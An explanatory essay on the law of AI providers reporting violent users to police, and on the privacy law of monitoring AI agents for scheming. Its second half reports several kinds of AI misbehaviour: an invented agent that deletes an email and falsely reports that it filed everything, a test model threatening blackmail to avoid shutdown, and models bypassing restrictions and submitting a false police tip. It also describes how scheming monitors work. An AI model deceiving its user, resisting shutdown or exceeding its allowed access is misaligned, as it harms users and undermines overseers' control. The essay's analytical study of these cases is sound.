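Providers that scan conversations sometimes find a user who seems ready to kill someone. American and Canadian law allows them to tell the police in an emergency but does not require it. EU law requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life, though a chatbot may not count as one. These rules became a political issue in February 2026, when a teenager whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned carried out a mass shooting in Canada.

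### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI found activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account. After employees discussed what to do, the company banned the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet its standard for a report, which the Canadian law professor Michael Geist gives in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

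On 10 February 2026 the user killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five pupils and a staff member at a nearby secondary school, and then herself. The Korean lawyer Jung Ho-seon puts the number of injured at 27 in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (2026).

Two weeks later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. The Logic reported that he was disappointed that the company brought no substantial new safety measures. OpenAI wrote to him that week that, under its revised rules, it would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account now. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the company worked on the criteria for several months with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The main change lets staff refer a user when there may be a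 risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not stated the target, means and timing of an attack.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and more transparency about its reports. Solomon then asked the company to reassess messages it had flagged over the previous year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that this work had begun, according to The Logic. Looser criteria will also catch more people who would never hurt anyone, and we cannot estimate how many from one well-known account.

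The victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI in California. Jung counts seven suits from April, another 30 from September, and the province's own, filed on 21 September. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the user, and that its GPT-4o model was a defective product because it reinforced violent thinking instead of discouraging it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

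Altman apologised in April for not telling the police, but an apology does not establish liability. Jung points out that OpenAI's own threshold does not decide what the law required. The plaintiffs have yet to prove how specific the conversations were or that a report would have prevented the attack.

American law does not usually require people to warn others about a dangerous person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and nobody warned her before he did. California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Plaintiffs could argue that a company owes a similar duty if people use its chatbot as a counsellor. OpenAI could answer that a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the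 danger, while a provider sees fragments of text from hundreds of millions of strangers. That argument is weaker if trained staff have read the conversations and banned the user.

### The Florida arrest

In late September 2026, police in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman over messages she sent to Anthropic's Claude. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises the arrest report. She allegedly wrote on 26 September that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated system reportedly flagged the messages, and human reviewers decided to alert the police. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she told officers that she used Claude like a diary.

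Anthropic's published policy allows it to disclose a user's information without legal process if it believes that an emergency may lead to imminent death or physical harm and that disclosure may prevent it. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed this case. The company also did not immediately reply to Gizmodo, Dellinger's outlet. The account of what its software and reviewers did therefore rests on a police document.

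The Florida messages named a target, mentioned a weapon and announced an immediate attack, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's old standard. The two cases therefore don't show that Anthropic reports users more readily than OpenAI.

The prosecution may be harder to justify than the report. Florida's law on written threats covers a threat sent in a way that allows another person to view it, and prosecutors can point out that Anthropic's reviewers could view these messages. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A woman who thought she was writing in a diary can say that she expected no readers, so the state may fail to convict her even if the police had good reason to visit her.

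### Permission in the United States and Canada

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), lets a provider disclose the contents of a user's communications to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers names and account records. The provider doesn't need a judge's approval, and its belief about the danger can be mistaken as long as it is sincere.

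OpenAI's old threshold closely resembled this emergency exception. If its staff sincerely believed in June 2025 that no attack was imminent, they could not have used the exception to send the conversations to the police. The new criteria fit the exception as long as staff still find a possible emergency. The more a provider reports users whose conversations are worrying but don't suggest an emergency, the more it has to rely on another exception, such as the consent users give in its terms of service.

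The emergency exception does not on its face let an American provider send the contents of a chat directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), because it covers only governmental entities, which the Act defines as American federal, state or local bodies. The provider could go through the FBI or rely on consent. It can share a user's name and account records more freely, because the Act's limits on disclosing them apply only to disclosures to American authorities.

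Canada's federal privacy law for companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, gives them two main ways to report a user. Section 7(3)(e) lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or safety. The company must then inform the user in writing without delay, which could alert a user who is planning an attack. Section 7(3)(d), which has no similar notice requirement, lets a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, ongoing or imminent crime.

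The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar dilemma for professionals who must keep secrets in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A psychiatrist hired by defence lawyers had learned that their client planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court held that public safety can override even lawyer-client privilege, and told judges to consider whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger is imminent. A chatbot conversation has less legal protection than advice from a lawyer, so a provider could reasonably report a danger that is somewhat less clear or less imminent.

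A law that allows a company to disclose user data does not give the police the power to demand it. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the police asked an internet company for the name behind an IP address without a warrant, and argued that the privacy statute allowed the company to answer. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was an unreasonable search under section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Officers who receive a report from an AI provider will therefore usually need a judge's authorisation before they ask for the rest of the user's history, unless an emergency leaves no time to get it.

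### The European duty

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, whether they have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. Once the service becomes aware of information that raises such a suspicion, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, Europol, or both.

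Under Article 18, suspicion is enough to require a report, and the danger need not be imminent. A hosting service that used OpenAI's 2025 standard would therefore risk breaking the law. It is less clear whether Article 18 would have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge account, because violent fantasies do not always make a crime likely.

The article requires a company to act on what it knows but not to go looking, which fits the Act's ban on general monitoring. A company clearly knows about a threat that its reviewer has read. Whether it is "aware" of a conversation that only a classifier has flagged is unsettled. If every flag counted, providers would have to send the police many false alarms, so courts would do better to hold that the duty begins once a person has read the conversation, provided that the company does not leave flags unread to escape the duty.

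Article 18 covers only hosting services, and ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not determine whether it is a hosting service. The reporting duty is most likely to apply to features that store users' content, such as saved conversations.

A provider outside Article 18 may still report an emergency, because the GDPR allows companies to process personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice refused to let a social network rely on this basis in a purely abstract and preventive way. The basis would support a report about one user who threatens a school, but not a standing arrangement to share flags with the police.

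### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. Geist writes in *Everything All At Once* that the bill's direct response to Tumbler Ridge is a duty to interrupt dangerous conversations. The bill contains no duty to call the police.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service partly by whether people could use it to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Geist objects that this criterion depends on what a service can do rather than on its purpose, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet it. The bill's duties would apply to services above a user threshold that the cabinet has yet to set, and to smaller services that the cabinet designates as posing a significant risk. Because the definition requires a publicly accessible website or app, a programming interface that businesses build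 on would probably fall outside it.

Operators of regulated chatbots would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content, which include incitement to violence and terrorist material;
- interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure or kill someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available at that moment;
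- reduce the risk of harmful behaviour, such as posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into emotional attachment, or encouraging violence;
- give users a way to flag failures and a person to contact;
- submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish it without trade secrets and certain other details.

#### No duty to search

Section 12 of Canada's Bill C-34 would not require operators to search proactively for harmful content. The one exception is that the Commission could require technology that stops users from uploading child sexual abuse material. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* presents the lack of a general duty to search as a protection for expression, and the bill's exclusion of private messaging as a protection for privacy.

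Both protections are weaker for chatbots than they appear. The exclusion of private messaging covers social media and other online services but not chatbots. A service can interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill only if software checks every message for such intentions. Section 12 does not remove the need for these checks, because "harmful content" is defined by seven categories, and a user's confession of a plan will often fall outside them.

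An operator could meet the duty with very little intrusion. The model already must process each message to answer it, so it could detect the intention and show the crisis service without creating a flag or log for anyone to read. The bill requires the interruption but does not require anyone to review it.

#### Disclosure about the police

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm to another person. The guidelines would also cover what information to send and how. The Commission would first have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner. If it rejected any of the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, it would have to tell him why.

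Such guidelines are advisory. An operator would have to state in its safety plan what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide whether to contact the police. It would also have to tell the Commission how many reports it made, which police forces received them and the circumstances of each one. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything else about the reports that could prejudice an investigation.

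The regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, for breaches of the Act, though due diligence would be a defence. Since no section requires an operator to follow the guidelines on police reports, ignoring them should not by itself lead to a penalty, but it could still lead to costly lawsuits. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that published plans may help plaintiffs build class actions. A plaintiff could also cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

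The minister would have to begin a review within three years of the review clause taking effect, examining how well voluntary reporting works and whether to make it compulsory. A report to Parliament would be due within a year of the review's completion.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The committee has argued mostly about the definition of hate and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

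Even if the bill passed quickly, new rules would not follow soon. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who cited the government's estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Until then, each company will use its own criteria to decide when to report Canadian users to the police.

### American bills on compulsory reporting

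Members of Congress have tried several times to require reports that the law only permits. In 2015 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed that internet companies be required to report terrorist activity they knew about, modelled on the law on child abuse material. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, would have required online services to report suspicious messages connected with major crimes to the Justice Department, and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to do so. A 2023 bill named after Cooper Davis, a teenager who died after taking a counterfeit pill containing fentanyl, would have required services to report certain drug offences. All these versions lapsed when their Congress ended.

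None of the three was written with chatbots in mind. A similar law for AI providers would still start from a fairly strong legal position, because American courts distinguish a duty to report from a duty to search. Its weak point would be vagueness. A company can usually recognise an abuse image, but "suspicious" could cover a crime novelist's research or a teenager's bad joke.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

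Owen and Hayes (2026) argued for immediate regulation in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo sent to Canadian ministers on 24 February, the day OpenAI's staff came to Ottawa. The shooting lends some support to their call for speed. Without a law, a company sets its own threshold for reporting users to the police and can change it at any time, and outsiders learned OpenAI's threshold only after eight people had died. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, adds that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle what companies should do when their systems detect alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

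Geist accepts the need for rules but opposes a duty to report. He sees regulating a chatbot's output as very different from making a company monitor what users write. A low threshold could lead police to investigate innocent users. He also expects the duty to spread to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, where the same reasoning would apply. He would make companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make, and let the government develop uniform standards if the published ones proved too strict. Bill C-34 largely follows this plan, and he has welcomed that part of the bill.

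Transparency would have exposed OpenAI's threshold to criticism before the shooting, but it would have changed the decision about that account only if the criticism had persuaded the company. Supporters of transparency can reply that a statutory duty might not have changed the decision either. If the law had required reports of imminent and credible threats, OpenAI would have applied the same standard to the same conversations.

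Canada's Privacy Commissioner treats the duty to disclose as a separate question from permission to disclose. This matches current law, which allows companies to disclose in an emergency but doesn't require them to. Parliament could create a duty without first loosening the privacy rules, as it did in 2011 when it required internet companies to report child abuse material.

#### Would a duty reward companies for not looking?

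A company that must report what it finds but doesn't have to look can avoid the duty by looking less. Senator Ron Wyden made this objection to Feinstein's proposal in 2015. Negligence law can have a similar effect. Jung describes a paradox in which a provider that screens conversations may bear more responsibility than one that doesn't, because screening makes it appear to control the risk.

The record on child abuse material supports the objection only in part. Many American companies search for such material although the law requires them only to report what they find. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Google made nearly 1.5 million. Apple, with more than a billion devices in use, made 267. The duty to report has not stopped companies from searching, but it has not led Apple, which searches very little,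 to search more.

AI providers have other reasons to monitor conversations, including their reputation and the risk of lawsuits over what their models tell people. They would be more likely to cut back on human review than on automated checks. A company could let its software interrupt a dangerous conversation, as Bill C-34 requires, and arrange for no employee to learn of it. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a person to review the most serious flags, but it would then be ordering part of the search, which raises constitutional difficulties.

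#### Would penalties flood the police?

Penalties for missed threats can also produce too many reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argues that banks fearing large fines for overlooking money laundering report transactions that are hardly suspicious. Investigators can then get less information even though they receive more reports, because the useful ones are hard to find among the rest.

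A provider's financial incentive to report a user depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost it. Suppose it expects to lose F if it fails to report a real attacker and C if it reports a harmless user. It saves money by reporting whenever the probability of an attack is greater than C/(C + F). If the two costs are equal, it reports users who are more likely than not to attack. If F is 99 times C, it reports anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attacking. If a mistaken report costs it nothing, it reports anyone with any chance of attacking.

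Providers currently have a stronger incentive to report users than not to. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits over one user it did not report. American law, meanwhile, protects companies that disclose in good faith, so a harmless user whom the police visit will rarely win damages. Reporting can still do serious harm. Some people in a mental health crisis will face armed officers, and others will stop confiding in a chatbot even though they have no one else to talk to.

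Companies can make many mistakes when they report child abuse material, even though they are looking for images and not intentions. Irish police received 4,192 reports through the American centre in 2020 and confirmed abuse material in only about a fifth of them, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Predictions about violence would almost certainly be wrong more often, because few angry people become attackers.

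Both objections can be correct, but about different companies. A small provider may stop looking for threats, while a large one may report almost everything to avoid being seen to ignore them. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would be hard to defend for threats to life, but a legislature could penalise companies that have no working review process and spare those that make an honest mistake in reporting, or not reporting, a particular user.

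### How many users do providers report?

OpenAI says it sent 75,027 reports of child abuse material to the American centre in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The increase reflects more users, new image-upload features and better detection, so it is weak evidence of how much abuse there was.

Information about threats of violence comes largely from arrests. According to a Tom's Hardware headline linked from Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the Florida conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. Such a count includes only cases that became public. It leaves out reports that led nowhere, which would show whether a reporting threshold is too low. Bill C-34 would give Canadians the number of reports each large provider makes, but it would not require the provider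 to find out or publish how many of the reported users turned out to be dangerous.

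## Does watching a model for scheming mean watching its users and staff?

Checking whether an AI agent is deceiving people requires examining a record of what it did, and if the agent handles messages, that record contains a lot of what other people wrote. Data protection law therefore treats scheming detection as monitoring of people too. Providers still have a better case for it than for misuse detection, as long as nobody can use the findings against the user. No court appears to have ruled on scheming detection, and the closest decisions concern employers who read their staff's messages.

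### What a monitor examines

A monitor for scheming is usually software, often a second AI model. It can read the agent's reasoning trace for signs of a hidden plan. It can also compare the log of the agent's actions, such as opening files and sending emails, with what the agent told its user. A newer method examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, for patterns that researchers associate with deception.

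OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This helps a provider argue that reading traces is necessary, even though the method is not yet dependable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations to continuously monitor a model's thinking, actions and network activity when they test it without the usual cyber safeguards.

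If a provider stores a model's activations and links them to an account, they are probably personal data, even though they look less intrusive because a reviewer sees a score instead of sentences. The model computes activations from the user's text, and researchers have reconstructed much of a text from similar numbers.

### A manager's inbox

Suppose a manager at an insurance company in Nantes has an AI agent sort her email every morning. She tells it to file messages, draft replies and delete nothing. One day the inbox contains a team member's request for time off for chemotherapy, a union representative's notice of a strike ballot, a note from her husband about their son's school, and forty routine messages. The agent deletes the union notice to finish sooner, then reports that it has filed everything.

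To prove that the agent lied, a reviewer needs the manager's instruction, the deleted notice, the log of the deletion and the agent's report. The reasoning trace may show the motive, but it may also contain private facts about the manager and her colleagues. The reviewer could learn from it that the first sender is seriously ill, that the second organises for the union, and that the manager usually leaves her husband's messages until the evening.

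The GDPR protects sensitive data, including health and union membership, most strictly, and even a brief mention can trigger that protection. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer's mention of a colleague's foot injury on a web page was health data. An agent's one-line note about chemotherapy plainly also qualifies.

The provider can hide names from the reviewer, but the reviewer still needs to know what a message was to judge how serious it was for an agent to delete it. Deleting a strike notice, for example, is more serious than deleting an advertisement.

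### Tests on invented data

A provider can avoid most of these problems by testing the agent in a fictional company, because the GDPR does not cover fictional people. The Jerusalem Post reports that in one such test, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails, learned of a plan to shut the model down, and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The same test on a real company's emails would have exposed a real affair to everyone who read the results. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It has also published further case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or steered a human colleague.

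Tests have two weaknesses. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Tests can also affect the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

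#### Anthropic's October report

The best public account of what this kind of review finds is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). It groups the behaviour into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

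Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one form that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted. On 18 July, the model was working on a task that involved inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

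Few of these cases are clearly scheming. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. An agent can do that openly, so a monitor that looks only for forbidden actions will find many agents that disobeyed without deceiving anyone. To tell scheming from open disobedience, a reviewer has to read more of the record, including what the agent told people afterwards.

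Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. People outside the company therefore cannot work out how often such behaviour happens. A court would want to know this before accepting that a wide search was necessary.

Anthropic did give numbers for an earlier search, which it later expanded. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing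 else as serious.

Widening the search was a sensible response to a missed incident, and it did little harm to privacy because the transcripts came from testing and training. If a provider missed an incident in customers' conversations, its engineers would have the same reason to widen the search, but data minimisation would count heavily against searching hundreds of millions of records.

### The provider's own use

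AI companies use agents heavily themselves, often before outsiders have access to them. In the same *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that misalignment it already knows about, or that appears only in certain situations, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. A provider therefore has good reason to monitor its internal use first. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most remaining kinds of internal work by agents built on its most advanced models.

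When an AI company monitors its own agents, the personal data involved are mainly those of its engineers and of the job applicants, colleagues or customers whose details the agents handle. Data protection and employment law protect employees in Europe. The company controls the whole system, can explain the monitoring to everyone in advance, and needs no customer's permission. But an AI company's agents mostly write code and run experiments. If the company monitored only those agents, it could miss a model that behaves well on software tasks but lies about a hospital's waiting list or an insurer's inbox.

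### Business customers' use

The manager in Nantes is one of these users. Her record contains data about her, her staff and the insurer's clients. The provider needs its own legal basis to search it for scheming, as it does for a misuse scan, and its terms with the customer must allow the search. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have duties of professional secrecy and may be unable to accept those terms.

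Providers have agreed not to look at some of this use. OpenAI, for example, generally does not let its own reviewers see content from zero-retention customers.

The customer could do the checking itself. The insurer's security team would then receive the alert, open the trace and read the email about chemotherapy. The text would stay within the company, but its readers would work for the same employer as everyone whose emails are in the inbox, and that employer can discipline those employees. For the manager's staff, this may well be worse than review by a stranger at an AI company.

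Monitoring only the agents that businesses use would cover those with the most access to money, records and machinery. But it would miss the agents people use for their own affairs, where nobody else is likely to notice if the agent lies.

### Consumer use

Consumers' records are the most intimate, because people ask personal agents to deal with doctors, landlords and relatives. The GDPR normally exempts people who use an agent for purely private purposes, but not the agent's provider.

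Consumers also have no lawyers negotiating their contracts. In a research pilot for Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic ran analyses on about 750,000 conversations from April and May 2026, all from free and paid consumer plans. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The pilot was not a search for scheming, and the users whose coding sessions it sampled had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. But if providers decide where to look for scheming based on what their contracts allow, they will read the most private conversations first.

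They would also miss a lot. Many consumer conversations are short, and the model has no tools and little opportunity to act on a hidden aim. Long tasks in which the model has access to a company's systems happen mainly at work.

### What employers may monitor

When an agent works in an office, a log of its conduct also records somebody's working day. The leading European judgment on reading such material is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him.

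The Romanian courts sided with the company. By eleven votes to six, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that they had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It said that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. National courts must consider:

1. whether the employer told the employee in advance that it might monitor communications, and how;
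2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it read the content;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
6. whether the employee had adequate safeguards, in particular against an employer reading content without having warned of it.

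The insurer in Nantes could meet the first condition by telling staff that people may read the agent's traces, including the emails quoted in them. A general ban on private use would not be enough, since Bărbulescu knew about the ban and still won. The third condition is harder to meet. The Romanian courts had mentioned risks such as damage to the company's computer systems, but the Grand Chamber called these theoretical because nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had caused any such harm. An employer that cited only the general possibility of scheming would have the same difficulty. Its case would be stronger if it cited incidents like those in Anthropic's October report, particularly if they involved the model it uses.

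To meet the fourth condition, the insurer could start with the list of actions and open the emails only when the list contradicts the agent's report. The fifth condition would probably decide many cases. The insurer would be keeping to its stated aim if it used the trace to fix the agent, but not if it used the trace to reprimand the manager for writing to her husband during working hours.

Secret monitoring needs much stronger grounds than open monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber accepted ten days of hidden cameras over supermarket tills because the manager had found large losses and reasonably suspected serious theft. It said a slight suspicion would not be enough. An employer might want to hide a monitor for scheming from the model, but it has no comparable reason to hide the monitor's existence from honest staff.

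#### National rules and works councils

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or collective agreement. These rules must protect workers' dignity and rights, particularly regarding transparency, transfers within a corporate group and monitoring at work. The Court of Justice has twice refused to let such rules lower the GDPR's general standard. In a 2023 case about live-streamed lessons in the German state of Hesse, it held that national rules that merely repeat the GDPR do not count as more specific. In December 2024, in a case about a German company that had moved staff data to cloud software, it held that a workplace agreement must comply with the GDPR's ordinary rules and that judges can review it fully. An employer therefore cannot use such an agreement to authorise unlimited reading of agent logs.

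In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an insurer could not avoid it by saying the software monitors only the AI agent. A Hamburg labour court ruled in January 2024 that a company could let staff use ChatGPT without the council's agreement, partly because they used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did. By the same reasoning, the employer would need the council's agreement if it could open the logs.

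French law requires employers to consult on staff monitoring, but not to obtain agreement. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that a company with at least fifty employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces any means of monitoring staff. It must also tell each employee beforehand about any device that collects information about them. Any restriction of employees' rights must be justified by the task and proportionate to its aim.

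#### Permanent surveillance

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally regards permanent surveillance of employees as excessive and expects employers to check that no less intrusive method exists. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for filming staff continuously, with sound, and for using software that took regular screenshots of their computers and recorded periods of apparent inactivity.

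Whether an always-on scheming monitor amounts to permanent surveillance depends on how much of her day the manager spends working through the agent. The log covers only ten minutes if that is all she uses it for each morning, but if she also uses it to write reports, book meetings and answer clients, the log comes close to the screenshots for which the CNIL imposed that fine, with the agent's comments added. A monitor that keeps records only when the agent's report contradicts its actions would be much easier to defend.

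#### Finding agents nobody approved

An employer cannot check an agent it does not know about. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it. In November 2026 they published a free Windows program that looks for unapproved agents on work computers. Every hour it checks which programs are installed and which connect to AI services, but it never reads what anyone types. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block the agent.

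The researchers tested the detection program on one computer with twelve artificial agents and nine ordinary programs, repeating the test five times. It detected every agent in most runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. Two simpler rules, which looked only at how programs behaved, each flagged four of the nine ordinary programs. The trial was too small to show how well the detection program would work across a real company, but it suggests that an employer can learn a good deal about which agents are running without reading any messages.

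Even so, the program is legally a monitoring device, and Canale and Soulis treat it as one. They would rely on the employer's legitimate interest in security rather than on consent, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. They say that clicking the notice shows only that the employee has seen it. They also concede that hourly results together form a timeline of when a person works with an agent. A company report that lists only the tools found on each laptop is still likely to be personal data, since a laptop usually has one user.

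#### Outside Europe

American employers have far more freedom, because staff usually agree to monitoring when they accept the company's computer policy. Some states, including New York, require written notice. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Cole* (2012) that a teacher had a reasonable, though reduced, expectation of privacy in his work laptop. That decision restrains the police and public employers more than private companies, which in much of Canada are subject mainly to privacy statutes.

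### People who never agreed to anything

The manager chose the agent, or at least knows it exists, but the union representative, the colleague with cancer and the husband do not. They have the same rights under the GDPR as she does. The provider can't collect consent from everyone who might write to an inbox, so it would again have to rely on legitimate interests. It must normally inform people when it obtains their data from someone else. If contacting each of them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, it may publish a general notice instead, though few senders will read it.

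What people could reasonably expect counts for more. Someone who emails a manager about chemotherapy accepts that she will read the message, and perhaps that an assistant will. It is hard to argue that they expect a reviewer at an AI company to read it. Rules on the secrecy of communications may also protect the sender, especially if one company runs both the mailbox and the AI agent.

North American courts have also considered people in this position. In 2013 a federal judge in California let people without Gmail accounts sue Google for scanning messages they had sent to Gmail users. She rejected the argument that they had consented merely by sending an email. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada held that someone who sends a text message can still expect privacy in it when the police find it on the recipient's phone.

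A scheming agent can also hurt these outsiders. The agent in the example hid a strike notice from its reader, and the union representative would want someone to find out. Similarly, the police in Philadelphia learned of the false tip because Anthropic had gone back through its records. A provider could protect both correspondents' privacy and their interest in learning of harm by hiding their identities during review and notifying them only if the agent had harmed them.

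### Does it help that the target is a machine?

Supporters of scheming detection can say that a model has no right to privacy. A provider retrains or withdraws a model that it catches lying, while a user caught by a misuse scan may lose her account or face a police investigation. European judges consider such consequences, as the fifth *Bărbulescu* condition shows. Users also benefit directly from scheming detection. The manager would want to know that her agent had deleted an email and lied about it, so a provider can more easily argue that she expects the check.

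Consent can also work for scheming monitoring, though it is no use for a misuse scan. Every customer uses the same model, so a provider can look for scheming in the tasks of customers who volunteer. If a model schemes once in every 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 300,000 tasks has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one case.

Opponents can use the same arithmetic to argue that if 300,000 volunteered tasks are enough, the provider has no need to read everyone else's. The provider could answer that volunteers may use the model differently, and that detecting behaviour that occurs once in 100 million tasks would require a sample of 300 million. A sample also reveals a fault only after it has happened, while stopping an agent that is about to delete somebody's records requires a monitor running on that person's task. These are good reasons to check every agent's actions automatically,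 but much weaker reasons for people to read, or for the company to store, the traces of users who have not volunteered.

American case law gives the supporters some help. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department read the text messages on an officer's work pager to find out whether the monthly character limit was too low. The Supreme Court held that the search was reasonable, largely because it had a legitimate work-related purpose and was not excessively intrusive. The search began as a check on the character limit, but many of the messages were sexual, and the department passed the matter to internal affairs, which investigated the officer for conducting private business on duty.

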